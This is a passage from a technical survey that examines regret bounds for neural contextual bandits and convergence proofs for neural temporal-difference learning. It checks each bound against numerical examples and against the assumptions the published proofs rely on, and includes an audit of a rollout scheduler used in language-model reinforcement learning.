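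$$\sqrt{T}\,\bigl(G + S\sqrt{\lambda G}\bigr), \qquad G=\sum_i \log\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda}\Bigr), \qquad S^2 \ge \sum_i \frac{(u_i\cdot h)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where λ_i and *u_i* are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of *H* and *h* lists the expected rewards. Large eigenvalues make *G* large, and small ones make *S* large. If every projection *u_i* · *h* is at least some constant ξ below 1, no choice of eigenvalues keeps both small. Adding up the contributions of all *TK* eigenvalues gives a bound of at least ξ√*K* *T*. The proof is even wasteful here, because using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly raises this to ξ*KT*^1.5.

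The paper gets ξ = 1/√2 from a reward vector that makes a 45-degree angle with every eigenvector. No such vector exists when there are more than two eigenvectors, because the squared cosines must add up to 1. But the proof needs only projections of constant size, and a vector of *TK* rewards between 0 and 1 can be long enough to have them, up to a logarithmic factor.

A simpler argument works without an adversary. None of the *TK* eigenvalues is below λ₀, so *G* is at least *TK* log(1 + λ₀/λ). If λ₀ stays fixed as *T* grows, the bound grows at least as fast as *KT*^1.5 for every reward function. In the setting with four actions and 10,000 rounds, keeping *G* below 19 requires λ₀ below 0.0005. The required width contains the factor 1/λ₀⁴, which is then at least 10¹³.

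These results don't show that the algorithms fail. The paper's appendix has the heading "Ω(*T*) regret for NeuralUCB", but its theorems are about the regret bound, not the algorithm's actual regret. In the classification experiments, NeuralUCB had much lower regret than random choice on every dataset. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi listed tighter confidence intervals for kernel methods as an open problem in 2021, so the bound may be large because the analysis is loose.

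For some rewards, however, no informative regret bound is possible. Suppose that each round offers two contexts that never appear again, and that a separate fair coin toss for each round, made before the run, decides which context has expected reward 1 and which has 0. Earlier rounds give no information about the current toss, so every learner has an expected regret of *T*/2. Any guarantee that covers these rewards must therefore allow linear regret.

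### When the dimension stays small

The usual defence of these bounds is that real data have a simple structure. For the effective dimension to grow only logarithmically with *T*, the kernel's eigenvalues must fall exponentially, or only a fixed number of them can be large. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* states that polynomial decay is enough, but the ReLU kernel's eigenvalues fall polynomially and its effective dimension grows as a power of *T*.

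Contexts with few underlying features do not guarantee an informative bound. If 20-dimensional contexts all lie in a three-dimensional subspace, the exponent of *T* in Γ falls from 0.95 to 0.67, but Γ√*T* still grows faster than *T*. The low-dimensional structure has to be in the network's gradients, which are nonlinear in the input. The gradients do have this structure when a fixed list of contexts keeps recurring, which is why the effective dimension was only 1.7 for the two example inputs.

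A smooth reward function can keep *S* small, but it doesn't affect the effective dimension, which depends only on the contexts and the network. The RKHS of the ReLU kernel on the sphere contains, roughly, functions with *d*/2 square-integrable derivatives. In 20 dimensions, *S* is therefore guaranteed to stay bounded only for rewards with about ten square-integrable derivatives.

### Keeping the data independent of the noise

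The extra factor of √Γ in the NeuralUCB bound comes from its confidence ellipsoid, which has to remain valid although the algorithm chooses its actions after seeing earlier rewards. If the choices in a dataset do not depend on the noise in its rewards, the multiplier on the bonus at a single point is only

$$S + 2\nu\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)},$$

plus errors that vanish with width, as Salgia and colleagues prove. Making this hold for all 40,000 contexts at once replaces δ by δ/40,000, which gives *S* + 7.4 with ν = 1 and δ = 0.05. The ellipsoid gives about *S* + 32 when the log-determinant is 1,000.

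A "Sup" variant obtains this independence by sorting the rounds into about log₂ *T* groups according to how uncertain the chosen action was, and training a separate network on each group. Within a group, the choice depends on the bonuses and on the other groups' predictions, but not on the group's own rewards. Kassraie and Krause (2022) applied the technique to NeuralUCB and proved a regret bound of order √(Γ*T*) for ReLU networks.

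The drawback is that each network learns from only part of the data. With 10,000 rounds there are 14 groups, and the algorithm explores poor actions for longer than necessary. Salgia and colleagues' NeuralGCB algorithm reduces this over-exploration by taking the action with the best predicted reward more often, while limiting how many times it does so at each level of uncertainty. Their theorem covers activations of any smoothness *s* and keeps the same regret order. It assumes a reward in the RKHS, contexts on the sphere, a positive λ₀ and a width polynomial in *T*.

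In experiments with 2,000 rounds, NeuralGCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and the Sup variant. The networks had between 20 and 80 hidden units, and the synthetic rewards reached 4, although the theorem requires values between 0 and 1. For the 10 features used, √(Γ*T*) is about 1,400 before constants, so the theorem could not have predicted these results.

### Replacing uncertainty with regression

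Another approach predicts each action's reward and picks randomly, favoring actions with higher predictions, without using confidence bounds. An action whose predicted reward is Δ below the highest gets probability 1/(*K* + γΔ), and the action with the highest prediction gets the rest. In the two-point example, the predictions after one reward were 0.333 and 0.111, so with γ = 10 the second action has a probability of 24%.

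Foster and Rakhlin proved in 2020 that the regret of this method is at most of order √(*KTR*), where *R* is the squared-error regret of the predictions against the best predictor in hindsight. With online gradient descent, *R* is of order √*T*, so the bandit regret is of order √*K* *T*^0.75. For four actions and 10,000 rounds that is 2,000, regardless of the dimension. The omitted constant matters because *R* is also proportional to the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. That distance is bounded if the reward has a bounded RKHS norm. For the coin-toss rewards it grows as √*T*, which correctly makes the bound uninformative.

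*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* claims to reduce *R* to order log *T*, which gives its algorithm NeuSquareCB a regret bound of order √(*KT*). This bound doesn't depend on an effective dimension, and its only condition on the reward is that it lies between 0 and 1. A second algorithm, NeuFastCB, uses a different loss and has a bound of order √(*L*\**K*) + *K*, where *L*\* is the total loss of the best policy. Both theorems still assume a positive λ₀ and a very wide network, and they allow an adversary to choose the contexts.

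The coin-toss rewards are a counterexample to these theorems. If all the contexts are perpendicular to one another, λ₀ does not shrink as *T* grows, and the assumptions of the NeuSquareCB theorem hold. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, √(*KT*) is 141, but every learner has a regret of about 5,000.

The error is in how the proof obtains log *T*. The proof adds a small random term to the network's output so that the loss on each example has a single lowest point. It then relies on the claim that the loss rises by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from that point, with μ constant. But changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the network's output on the current example raises the loss only through the random term, which contributes an amount of order 1/√*m*. So μ is at most of that order, and since the regret bound is proportional to 1/μ, it gains a factor of √*m*.

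The experiments do not depend on this proof. NeuFastCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, NeuralTS, EE-Net and an ε-greedy network on all six classification datasets, averaged over 20 runs. Every 500 rounds, the test procedure showed more examples from the class the learner had misclassified most often. The theorems need smooth activations and a random term in the output, but the networks tested had 100 ReLU units and no random term. Neither algorithm inverts a matrix, so both need less computation than NeuralUCB.

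EE-Net (Ban et al., 2022) trains a second network to predict how much the learner would gain by exploring. Its bound of order √*T* also omits the effective dimension, but it assumes that the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, and the algorithm must store every past network and predict with one picked at random. The coin-toss problem remains under independent draws if every context is new, so a valid bound of this kind still needs a condition on the reward.

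### Ensembles and duels

*Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* uses the same *K* actions in every round, so the matrix *H* has only *K* rows and the effective dimension stays below a limit of about *K* however long the run is. The algorithm trains several networks on copies of the rewards with different random noise added, and in each round follows one of them, picked at random.

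The resulting bound, *d̃*^1.5 √*T*, can still be uninformative. For 50 random actions in 20 dimensions, the numbers used in the paper's experiments, *d̃* is above 30 at 10,000 rounds, so the bound is above 16,000. A learner that ignores the features and keeps an average reward for each of the *K* = 50 actions has regret of order √(*KT*), or about 700.

"Anytime" means the user does not need to know *T* in advance. The algorithm restarts at times that grow by a factor of 2.6, which multiplies the regret bound by at most 3.3. It must train new networks after each restart because the required width depends on *T*.

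In a duelling bandit, the learner picks two actions and observes only which one wins. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* covers results that arrive late or fail to arrive within a waiting window of *M* rounds. If results arrive in time with probability 0.8, the algorithm records a win that arrives in time as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and anything else as 0, so the average recorded value equals the probability of a win. The algorithm must know the probability that results arrive in time.

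For linear rewards, the regret bound is of order *Md*√*T*/(ρκ), where ρ is the arrival probability and κ, at most 1/4, is the smallest slope of the curve that maps reward differences to winning probabilities. With *d* = 20 features, *T* = 10,000 rounds and a window of *M* = 10, this expression is at least 80,000, while the largest possible regret is 40,000 for rewards between −1 and 1, since the regret counts both actions. The neural version uses the network's initial gradients as features, so it replaces *d* with the effective dimension, and it keeps the assumption on λ₀.

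### Auditing a scheduler for language-model training

*Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a neural bandit to the training of language models. A model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each maths question, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The scheduler, CBS, is a small network that scores rollouts and selects which ones to train on. Its ten input features include whether the answer was right, its length, the model's uncertainty about each word (the entropy) and the rollout's age. The scheduler's reward is the rise in the average mark from one round to the next, minus a penalty if entropy rises.

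The regret theorem of Lu and colleagues has the form √*T*(*d̃* + *S*√*d̃*) + √*T*, up to logarithms. Their main runs lasted 500 rounds, so the bound is below *T* only if *d̃* is less than about 21. If the features were spread evenly over the sphere in ten dimensions, the constant, linear and quadratic terms of a kernel with one hidden layer would alone give a *d̃* of about 42. Real features are more clustered, so *d̃* may be smaller, but Lu and colleagues do not report *d̃* or *S*.

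The table compares the conditions in the theorem and its proof with the experiments, which used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Condition | In the experiments | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler picks one rollout per round | It picks 1,024 from 2,048, or about 307 from 1,024 | No |
| It observes the reward of its choice | It sees one result for the whole batch and splits it by a formula | No |
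| Rewards lie between 0 and 1 | The entropy penalty has a weight of 100, so a rise of 0.02 subtracts 2 | No |
| Feature vectors have length 1 | The implementation details mention no rescaling | Unclear |
| λ₀ is positive | Feature vectors are rarely identical, but some are very close | Barely |
| Exploration stops after √*T* ≈ 22 rounds | It usually fills the first 50 rounds and never stops | No |
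| The width is at least *T*¹⁰ ≈ 10²⁷ | The scheduler is an ordinary small network | No |

Lu and colleagues extend the theorem to batches by treating each selected rollout as a separate choice, which multiplies the bound by the number selected. This assumes that the effects of different rollouts on the model add up.

Nearly identical feature vectors arise when a model gets every answer to a question wrong. Two such answers that also reach the length limit have the same mark, group average and length, so if both are new, they differ only in entropy. If their entropies differ by 0.001, the angle between their feature vectors is about 0.04 degrees, and λ₀ is at most about 0.0001.

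Exploration here means training on the newest rollouts. The proof assigns the maximum loss to each exploring round, and its schedule keeps the expected number of these rounds below 2√*T*, or about 45 when *T* = 500. Two of the three training methods used a minimum exploration probability of 0.2, which raises the expected number to about 150 and makes it grow in proportion to *T*.

Rescaling the rewards also hides a large constant. The theorem divides rewards by 2(1 + 100 log *N*), where *N* is the size of the model's vocabulary, to bring them between 0 and 1. For Qwen3's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, this divisor is about 2,400. Even a regret of √*T* = 22 on the new scale therefore corresponds to about 53,000 on the original scale, where the average mark can rise by at most 1 per round.

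The reward is also very noisy. The 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score rose by 19 percentage points over 500 rounds of GRPO, one of the three training methods, or about 0.0004 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round's average mark comes from 128 new questions with eight answers each. If about half of the answers are right, the difference between two rounds' average marks has a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.06 from the choice of questions and answers alone, at least 50 times the average improvement per round.

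The proof contains a contradiction. In the proof, the scheduler's weights stay so close to their initial values that no rollout's score changes by more than about 1/*T* during training. The proof also uses a lemma that some weights in the same small region accurately predict the rewards of all the rollouts. Both can hold only if the untrained network already predicts the rewards, but its outputs are close to zero and the rescaled rewards are close to 1/2.

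The case for the scheduler therefore rests on its measured results. Averaged over the three model sizes, scores on six maths benchmarks were between 1.7% and 8.5% higher with the scheduler than with the same training method without it. With the 4-billion-parameter model and GSPO, another of the three methods, the average score was 43.9 with the scheduler, 40.6 with randomly selected rollouts and 44.1 with no selection. The scheduler's choices were therefore better than chance, but its score was slightly below that of training without selection.

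## Proving that value estimates converge for a fixed policy

In a bandit problem, each reward is a noisy observation of the number the network should predict. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the target combines the reward with the network's own estimate for the next state, so each update changes the targets of later updates. The basic theorems concern policy evaluation, in which the policy stays fixed and the algorithm only estimates its values.

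### Why TD learning is not gradient descent

A natural loss is the squared Bellman error, the average squared gap between a state's estimated value and the expected reward plus γ times the expected estimate at the next state. Its gradient contains a product of two averages over the next state, so estimating the gradient without bias requires two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state, but an agent moving through an environment gets only one. TD learning avoids this problem by treating the reward plus γ times the next state's estimate as a constant and differentiating only the current state's estimate, which gives a "semi-gradient".

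The semi-gradient is not the gradient of any loss. For a true gradient, the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so two values must affect each other's updates equally. Suppose an agent cycles through states 1, 2 and 3, with γ = 0.9 and a separate stored value for each state. Each state gets a third of the updates. Raising the value of state 2 by 1 adds 0.3 to the rate of change of state 1's value, but raising the value of state 1 has no effect on the update of state 2.

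Ollivier (2018) proved one exception in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*. TD learning is gradient descent, even with a nonlinear network, if the policy is reversible, meaning that the agent moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back. But an agent that makes progress towards a goal mostly moves one way, and Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2023) remark in *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* that policies are almost never reversible in practice.

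### The dynamics of the error

Let *e* be the vector of errors, with one entry per state for the estimate minus the true value. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix of state frequencies in the data and *P* the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities. With very small steps, the average TD update moves the weights at the rate −∇*V*ᵀ*D*(*I* − γ*P*)*e*, where ∇*V* has one row of weight-gradients per state. The chain rule then gives

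$$e' = -K\,D\,(I-\gamma P)\,e,$$

where *K* is the kernel matrix over the states. Regression on the true values would give the same equation without the factor *I* − γ*P*.

If *K* is fixed and invertible, the squared RKHS norm of the error, *e*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*e*, changes at the rate −2*e*ᵀ*D*(*I* − γ*P*)*e*. It therefore falls whenever *e*ᵀ*D*(*I* − γ*P*)*e* is positive. If *D* holds the policy's long-run frequencies μ, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the average squared error is the same at both. Replacing each product *e*(*s*)*e*(*s′*) with half of *e*(*s*)² + *e*(*s′*)² − (*e*(*s*) − *e*(*s′*))² then gives

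$$e^\top D(I-\gamma P)e = (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)e(s)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{s,s'}\mu(s)P(s'|s)\bigl(e(s)-e(s')\bigr)^2.$$

Neither term can be negative, so the error shrinks. This argument fails with the wrong mix of states. In the earlier model with values *w* and 2*w*, trained only on moves from A to B with γ = 0.99, the left-hand side is *w*(*w* − 1.98*w*) = −0.98*w*², so the error grows.

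The factor 1 − γ makes TD learning slow. Suppose the two inputs 60 degrees apart represent two states, the next state is equally likely to be either one, and γ = 0.9. An error that is equal in size but opposite in sign on the two states shrinks at the rate 1/6, as in regression, because it averages to zero over the next state. An error that is the same on both states shrinks at the rate 1/30, compared with 1/3 in regression. It falls to 1% of its initial size at time 138, which is ten times as long as regression takes.

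All this assumes a fixed kernel. Without one, the estimates can diverge even when the data come from the policy itself. In the 1990s Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a value function with a single weight for a problem with three states and no rewards. As the weight changes, the three estimates move along a spiral. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, explain that only the part of the TD update along the curve takes effect. On this spiral that part always points outwards, so the estimates diverge.

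Brandfonbrener and Bruna also proved that TD learning converges from any starting weights if the condition number of the kernel matrix (the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue) always stays below a measure of how reversible the environment is. For the three-state cycle with γ = 0.9, this measure is 7.9. If the three inputs are all 60 degrees apart, the condition number starts at 2.5, so the kernel can change a good deal during training and still meet the condition. If they are 10 degrees apart, the condition number starts at 41 and the theorem does not apply, but TD learning would still converge if the kernel stayed fixed.

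For ReLU networks of any width, the average size of the value estimates provably always returns to near or below the average size of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. This rules out endless growth like that in the spiral example, but the threshold is loose. With rewards of size 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 10, which is as large as any true value could be.

### The algorithm of Cai and colleagues

Cai and colleagues prove convergence by making the network so wide that its kernel hardly changes. They use the two-layer ReLU network with fixed random output signs and train only the first layer. The input *x* is a vector of length 1 that describes a state and an action, so the network estimates the value of taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The algorithm starts from random weights *W*(0) and repeats five steps:

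1. It draws a state, action, reward *r*, next state and next action from the policy's long-run distribution. Call the two state-action vectors *x* and *x′*.
2. It computes the TD error, δ = *Q*(*x*) − *r* − γ*Q*(*x′*).
3. It moves the weights by −ηδ times the gradient of *Q*(*x*).
4. If the weights are now further than *B* from *W*(0), it moves them straight back until the distance is *B*. This distance is the projection radius.
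5. It updates a running average of the weights.

After *T* steps it returns the network with the average weights. The step size η is the smaller of (1 − γ)/8 and 1/√*T*.

In the example with two states, suppose the reward is 1 in state A and 0 in state B, so the true values are 5.5 and 4.5. With γ = 0.9 and *T* = 10,000, the step size is 0.01. If the outputs start at zero and the first sample is a move from A to B, then δ = −1. In a very wide network, the output at A rises by 0.005 and the output at B by 0.0017. If the second sample is a move from B to A, its target is 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045, so the estimate for B rises again even though the reward in B is 0.

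The projection radius *B* limits which values the network can represent. Fitting 5.5 and 4.5 exactly requires moving the weights a distance of 8.7, so the estimates cannot become correct if *B* is less than 8.7.

### The proof

The proof first compares the network with its linearisation. As in the regression proof of Du and colleagues, only units that started close to their boundary can have switched on or off. If a unit has moved a distance *d_r*, switching changes the output by at most *d_r*/√*m*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared gap between the network and its linearisation is at most *B*² times the share of units that have switched. Since the units move by at most *B*/√*m* on average, that share is of order *B*/√*m*, so the squared gap is of order *B*³/√*m*.

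This step needs an assumption about the data, because each unit's movement depends on its initial weights and those weights can no longer be treated as random. Cai and colleagues assume that for any direction *u*, the probability that *u* · *x* lies within τ of zero is at most a constant times τ. The assumption fails if any input feature is exactly zero with positive probability, as happens when 0s and 1s encode the actions. It also fails for any finite set of states, including the two in the example.

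The second step identifies the function that the linearised algorithm should converge to. The Bellman operator replaces each estimate with the expected reward plus γ times the expected estimate at the next state. The linearised network may be unable to represent the result with weights inside the ball, so the proof projects it onto the closest function that the network can represent. When distance is measured under the policy's long-run distribution, the Bellman operator shrinks the distance between any two functions to at most γ times its original value, and the projection never increases it. The combined operator therefore has exactly one fixed point. Let *W*\* be weights that produce it.

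The third step shows that each update moves the weights towards *W*\*. Let *f* be the difference between the linearised outputs at the current weights and at *W*\*. The inner product of the average update with the direction to *W*\* is at least η times *e*ᵀ*D*(*I* − γ*P*)*e* with *f* in place of *e*, which is at least η(1 − γ) times the average of *f*². This gives

$$\lVert W(t+1)-W^*\rVert^2 \le \lVert W(t)-W^*\rVert^2 - \bigl(2\eta(1-\gamma)-8\eta^2\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] + \text{errors}.$$

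The 8η² term accounts for overshooting. Pulling the weights back into the ball cannot increase their distance to *W*\*, because *W*\* is in the ball.

Finally, the proof sums this inequality over all *T* steps. The squared distance starts at no more than *B*² and cannot become negative, so the average of *f*² over the run is at most about *B*²/(η(1 − γ)*T*), plus errors. Because the linearised output is linear in the weights, its squared error at the average weights is no larger than the average squared error, which is why the algorithm averages the weights.

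The errors come from linearisation and from random samples. Each random sample adds η² times its variance σ², so a larger step makes faster progress but adds more noise, and a step of 1/√*T* balances the two. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q_{\text{out}}-Q_{W^*})^2\bigr] \le \frac{16(B^2+\sigma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{T}} + O\!\left(B^3 m^{-1/2}+B^{5/2}m^{-1/4}\right).$$

The width term of order *m*^(−1/4) comes from the error in the semi-gradient. The squared error is of order *B*³/√*m*, so its square root is of order *B*^(3/2)*m*^(−1/4), and the proof multiplies this by the distance to *W*\*, which is of order *B*.

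### What the bound amounts to

Halving the width term takes 2⁴ = 16 times the width. But the bound is on the squared error, so halving a typical error means dividing its square by 4. This takes 4⁴ = 256 times the width for the width term and 16 times as many samples for the first term.

The assumption about the data excludes the two-state example, but we can still put its numbers into the formula. With *B* = 8.7, γ = 0.9 and no noise, the first term is about 122,000/√*T*. Predicting zero everywhere gives an average squared error of 25, and the bound falls below that only after about 23 million samples. With a step size of 0.01, the average dynamics of the linearised network would reduce the slower component of the error to 1% of its initial value in about 14,000 steps.

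The width term contains *B*^(5/2), so making it smaller than 1 requires a width of *B*¹⁰, or about 2.6 billion units, if the omitted constant is 1. The constant includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which would multiply this width by 10,000 when γ = 0.9.

### When the true values lie outside the class

The theorem shows convergence to the fixed point, which equals the true value function only if the linearised network can represent that function inside the ball. For an infinitely wide network, these are functions whose difference from the initial output has an RKHS norm of at most *B*. Otherwise, Cai and colleagues prove that

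$$\lVert Q_{W^*}-Q^\pi\rVert \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \Pi Q^\pi - Q^\pi\rVert,$$

where *Q*^π is the true value function and Π*Q*^π is the closest function in the class. The argument is short. The distance from the fixed point to Π*Q*^π is at most γ times the distance from the fixed point to *Q*^π, because both are results of applying the projected Bellman operator. The triangle inequality gives the rest.

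Neither more samples nor a wider network removes this error. In the example with *B* = 4, the network's smallest possible error is about 2.7, and the bound allows the fixed point's error to be ten times as large. Predicting zero gives an error of only 5.0. A larger *B* reduces the approximation error but increases every other term in the theorem.

### More layers and consecutive samples

An agent follows a path on which each state depends on the last, so its samples are not independent draws from the long-run distribution. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) proves convergence for such data and for ReLU networks of any depth. Its theorem is about Q-learning, which is the same as TD learning when each state has only one action. Cai and colleagues also extend their own theorem to deeper networks and consecutive samples in appendices.

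The analysis of consecutive samples assumes that the distribution of states converges geometrically to its long-run form. A sample is then nearly independent of the weights from some number of steps earlier, and the weights have changed only slightly since. In Tian and colleagues' version, this adds a term of order log *T*/((1 − β)√*T*) to the bound, where β is the factor by which the influence of the starting state shrinks per step. If β = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − β) is 100.

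*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and Gu's bound has the form *T*^(−1/2) + *m*^(−1/6), plus the projection error. Halving the term in the width *m* therefore requires a network 64 times as wide.

The projection radius in this theorem shrinks as 1/√*m* because of how Xu and Gu scale the network. They use the same scaling as NeuralUCB, so each weight is 1/√*m* times the corresponding weight in a network whose weights start with variance 1. A radius of *C*/√*m* in their scaling is therefore a fixed radius of *C* in the other. This answers Tian and colleagues' criticism that the shrinking radius pins the network to its starting point.

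The assumption about the gradients is a more serious problem. According to Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024), in *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Xu and Gu assume that the covariance matrix of the initial gradients is positive definite. This is impossible for a ReLU network without biases whose layers all train. Scaling up one layer and scaling down another by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient at every input is perpendicular to the direction of this rescaling in weight space.

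### Limiting each unit's movement

Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*, replace the single ball with a limit of *R*/√*m* on how far each hidden unit may move. The total distance can still reach *R*, but a small group of units cannot account for all of it. At any input, at most a fraction of order *R*/√*m* of the units can then switch, and each changes the output by at most *R*/*m*. The linearisation error is therefore of order *R*²/√*m*, compared with *B*^(3/2)*m*^(−1/4) in the proof of Cai and colleagues.

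For a target error of ε, their theorem needs a width of order 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ samples. The theorem of Cai and colleagues needs a width of order 1/ε⁸ for the same error. Other papers give this width as 1/ε⁴ because they measure the squared error.

Cayci and colleagues avoid projection error by assuming that the network can represent the true value function. To represent it, a unit with initial weights *w* should move by *v*(*w*)/√*m*, where the length of *v*(*w*) never exceeds a constant ν. This is stricter than a bounded RKHS norm, which limits only the average squared length. They also include biases, so the kernel's functions can approximate any continuous value function, though ν may have to be large.

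If the value is 10 at some input of length 1, ν must be at least 20. With ν = 20, a limit *R* just above 20, γ = 0.9, four input features and a failure probability of 0.1, the theorem requires about 11 billion hidden units to guarantee an error of at most 4. The printed formula gives about 670,000 samples, but its 1/√*T* term is missing a factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 that follows from the inequality used to derive it. Including that factor makes the number of samples 100 times larger, about 67 million.

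They also analyse TD learning without projection, relying on early stopping. The proof shows that, with high probability, no unit has moved too far by the time training stops. In the same example, this requires a width of about 3 × 10²³, and the guarantee holds with a probability of only 60%.

### Fixed radius and smooth activations

Tian and colleagues allow any depth and any fixed radius, and they drop the assumption about the distribution of inputs. They compare the result with the best neural network in the ball instead of the best linearised one. If that network is within ε of the true value in every state, the average squared error relative to it is

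$$O(\varepsilon) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right),$$

where the last term also contains 1/(1 − γ)².

The proof measures the error by *e*ᵀ*D*(*I* − γ*P*)*e* and splits the average update into three parts. The first moves the weights towards the best network by exactly this quantity. The second comes from the change in the gradient within the ball, which is of order 1/√*m* because the second derivative of a wide, smooth network is also of that order. The third comes from the approximation error ε. The theorem covers activation functions such as tanh and GELU but not ReLU, which has no bounded second derivative.

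The theorem stays in the kernel regime, even though it does not mention a linearised network. In a ball of fixed radius, the gradients, and therefore the kernel, change less and less as the width grows. Tian and colleagues expect a very wide network to be little better than random linear features. They recommend widths of around 100, where 1/√*m* is 0.1 before constants. The paper's definition of the network has an extra factor of 1/√*m*, which would stop a wide network from learning anything inside a fixed ball. An appendix uses the correct scaling for one hidden layer.

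The O(ε) term bounds a squared error, so an approximation error of 0.01 can lead to a typical error of order 0.1, or 0.3 after including a factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. In the bound of Cai and colleagues, the approximation error appears squared, as 2ε²/(1 − γ)², which gives a typical error of 0.14 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

In the same appendix, Tian and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer converges without projection if it starts within a distance of order √*m* from weights that represent the true values exactly. The proof requires every change of weights to affect the output in some state. This is impossible if the network has more weights than there are states, so the theorem does not apply to over-parameterised networks on a finite set of states.

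### A faster rate

Ke and colleagues improved the convergence rate from 1/√*T* to 1/*T*, up to logarithms, where *T* is the number of samples. In a wide network, many directions in weight space have no effect on the linearised output at any state the policy visits. Earlier proofs measured the distance to one fixed solution *W*\*, including movement in these irrelevant directions. Ke and colleagues instead compare the weights at each step with the solution that matches them in all the irrelevant directions. In the remaining directions, the update pulls the weights towards this solution in proportion to their distance from it, which gives the faster rate. The algorithm returns its final weights rather than an average.

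The proof assumes that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the gradient covariance stays above some λ₀ at every large enough width. The bound contains

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\lambda_0^2\,T},$$

so a small λ₀ can cancel the gain. The eigenvalues add up to the average kernel value of a state with itself. If that is 1/2 and there are *n* states with independent gradients, λ₀ is at most 1/(2*n*), and the term is at least 4*n*²/((1 − γ)²*T*). With 10,000 states and γ = 0.9, it falls below 1 only after 40 billion samples, even before constants. With continuous states, the number of nonzero eigenvalues grows with the width while their sum stays bounded, so no λ₀ satisfies the assumption.

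Ke and colleagues tested two-layer networks with the ELU activation on control tasks, using 2,000 sample points and 500 passes through them. They divided the continuous state space into a grid and treated all points in a cell as the same state, which made the number of states finite. Wider networks converged faster and reached a smaller TD error.

### Results from 2026

*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) extends these proofs to agents that see only part of the state. The data then come from a different process than the Markov chain on which the proof evaluates the estimates, and the proof uses a geometric mixing property to bound the gap. The approximation error falls with network width and depth only if the projection radius is large enough.

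*Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) studies TD learning with a gradient correction, which adds a term to the semi-gradient. Its two-layer version gives the last layer a higher learning rate than the first, so training the last layer is close to a linear problem with slowly changing features. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no known proof that gradient-based TD methods converge to a global solution when they use neural networks and learn from another policy's data. Li and colleagues analyse TD learning in which the features change.

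The table compares the analyses that use a wide network and a fixed policy. It states every bound on the squared error, without constants or logarithms. The last column shows how much wider the network must be to halve the width term.

| Analysis | Sampling | Layers | Activation | Limit on movement | Squared error | Width factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2019 | independent (consecutive in an appendix) | two (more in an appendix) | ReLU | fixed radius | *T*^(−1/2) + *m*^(−1/4) + projection error | 16 |
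| Xu and Gu, 2019 | consecutive | any number | ReLU | *m*^(−1/2) in their units, fixed in the others | *T*^(−1/2) + *m*^(−1/6) + projection error | 64 |
| Cayci and colleagues, 2021, no projection | independent | two | ReLU | none, early stopping | *T*^(−1/3) + *m*^(−1/3) | 8 |
| Cayci and colleagues, 2021, limit per unit | independent | two | ReLU | *R*/√*m* per unit | *T*^(−1/2) + *m*^(−1) | 2 |
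| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | both | any number | smooth | fixed radius | *T*^(−1/2) + *m*^(−1/2) + ε | 4 |
| Ke and colleagues, 2024 | consecutive | any number | smooth | fixed radius | *T*^(−1) + *m*^(−1/2) + projection error | 4 |

### Simulations on the projection radius

Tian and colleagues tested whether the radius matters in practice on three standard control tasks, Mountain Car, Cartpole and Acrobot. They first trained a policy for each task with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then used projected TD learning to estimate the policy's values. Each run took 2,000 steps, or 5,000 on Acrobot. They tried several widths and compared a constant radius with one that shrinks as 1/√*m*. During training they recorded the average Bellman error, how far the weights had moved from their initial values relative to the radius, and how much the gradient had changed since the start.

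Networks with a constant radius did much better than networks with a shrinking one, as the scaling predicts. When the weights start with variance 1, the gradient of the output has a length of order 1 at every width, so the output can change by at most about the radius. Cartpole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so its values are far above 1. A network with a radius of 1/√*m* cannot reach them, and it falls further short as the width *m* grows. The gradients also changed during training, so the networks were not behaving as linear models.

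The simulations therefore show that the total distance the weights may travel must not shrink as the network gets wider. They do not show a weakness in Xu and Gu's algorithm, because its radius is constant in these units.

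## Learning the best action: Q-learning, exploration and fixed datasets

The convergence proofs for TD learning rely on data from the policy being evaluated. An algorithm that looks for a better policy has to estimate the values of actions the better policy would take, often from old data or data that someone else collected. Combining such off-policy data with a trained value model and targets that depend on that model can make the estimates diverge, so researchers call this combination the "deadly triad".

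### Divergence from a single transition

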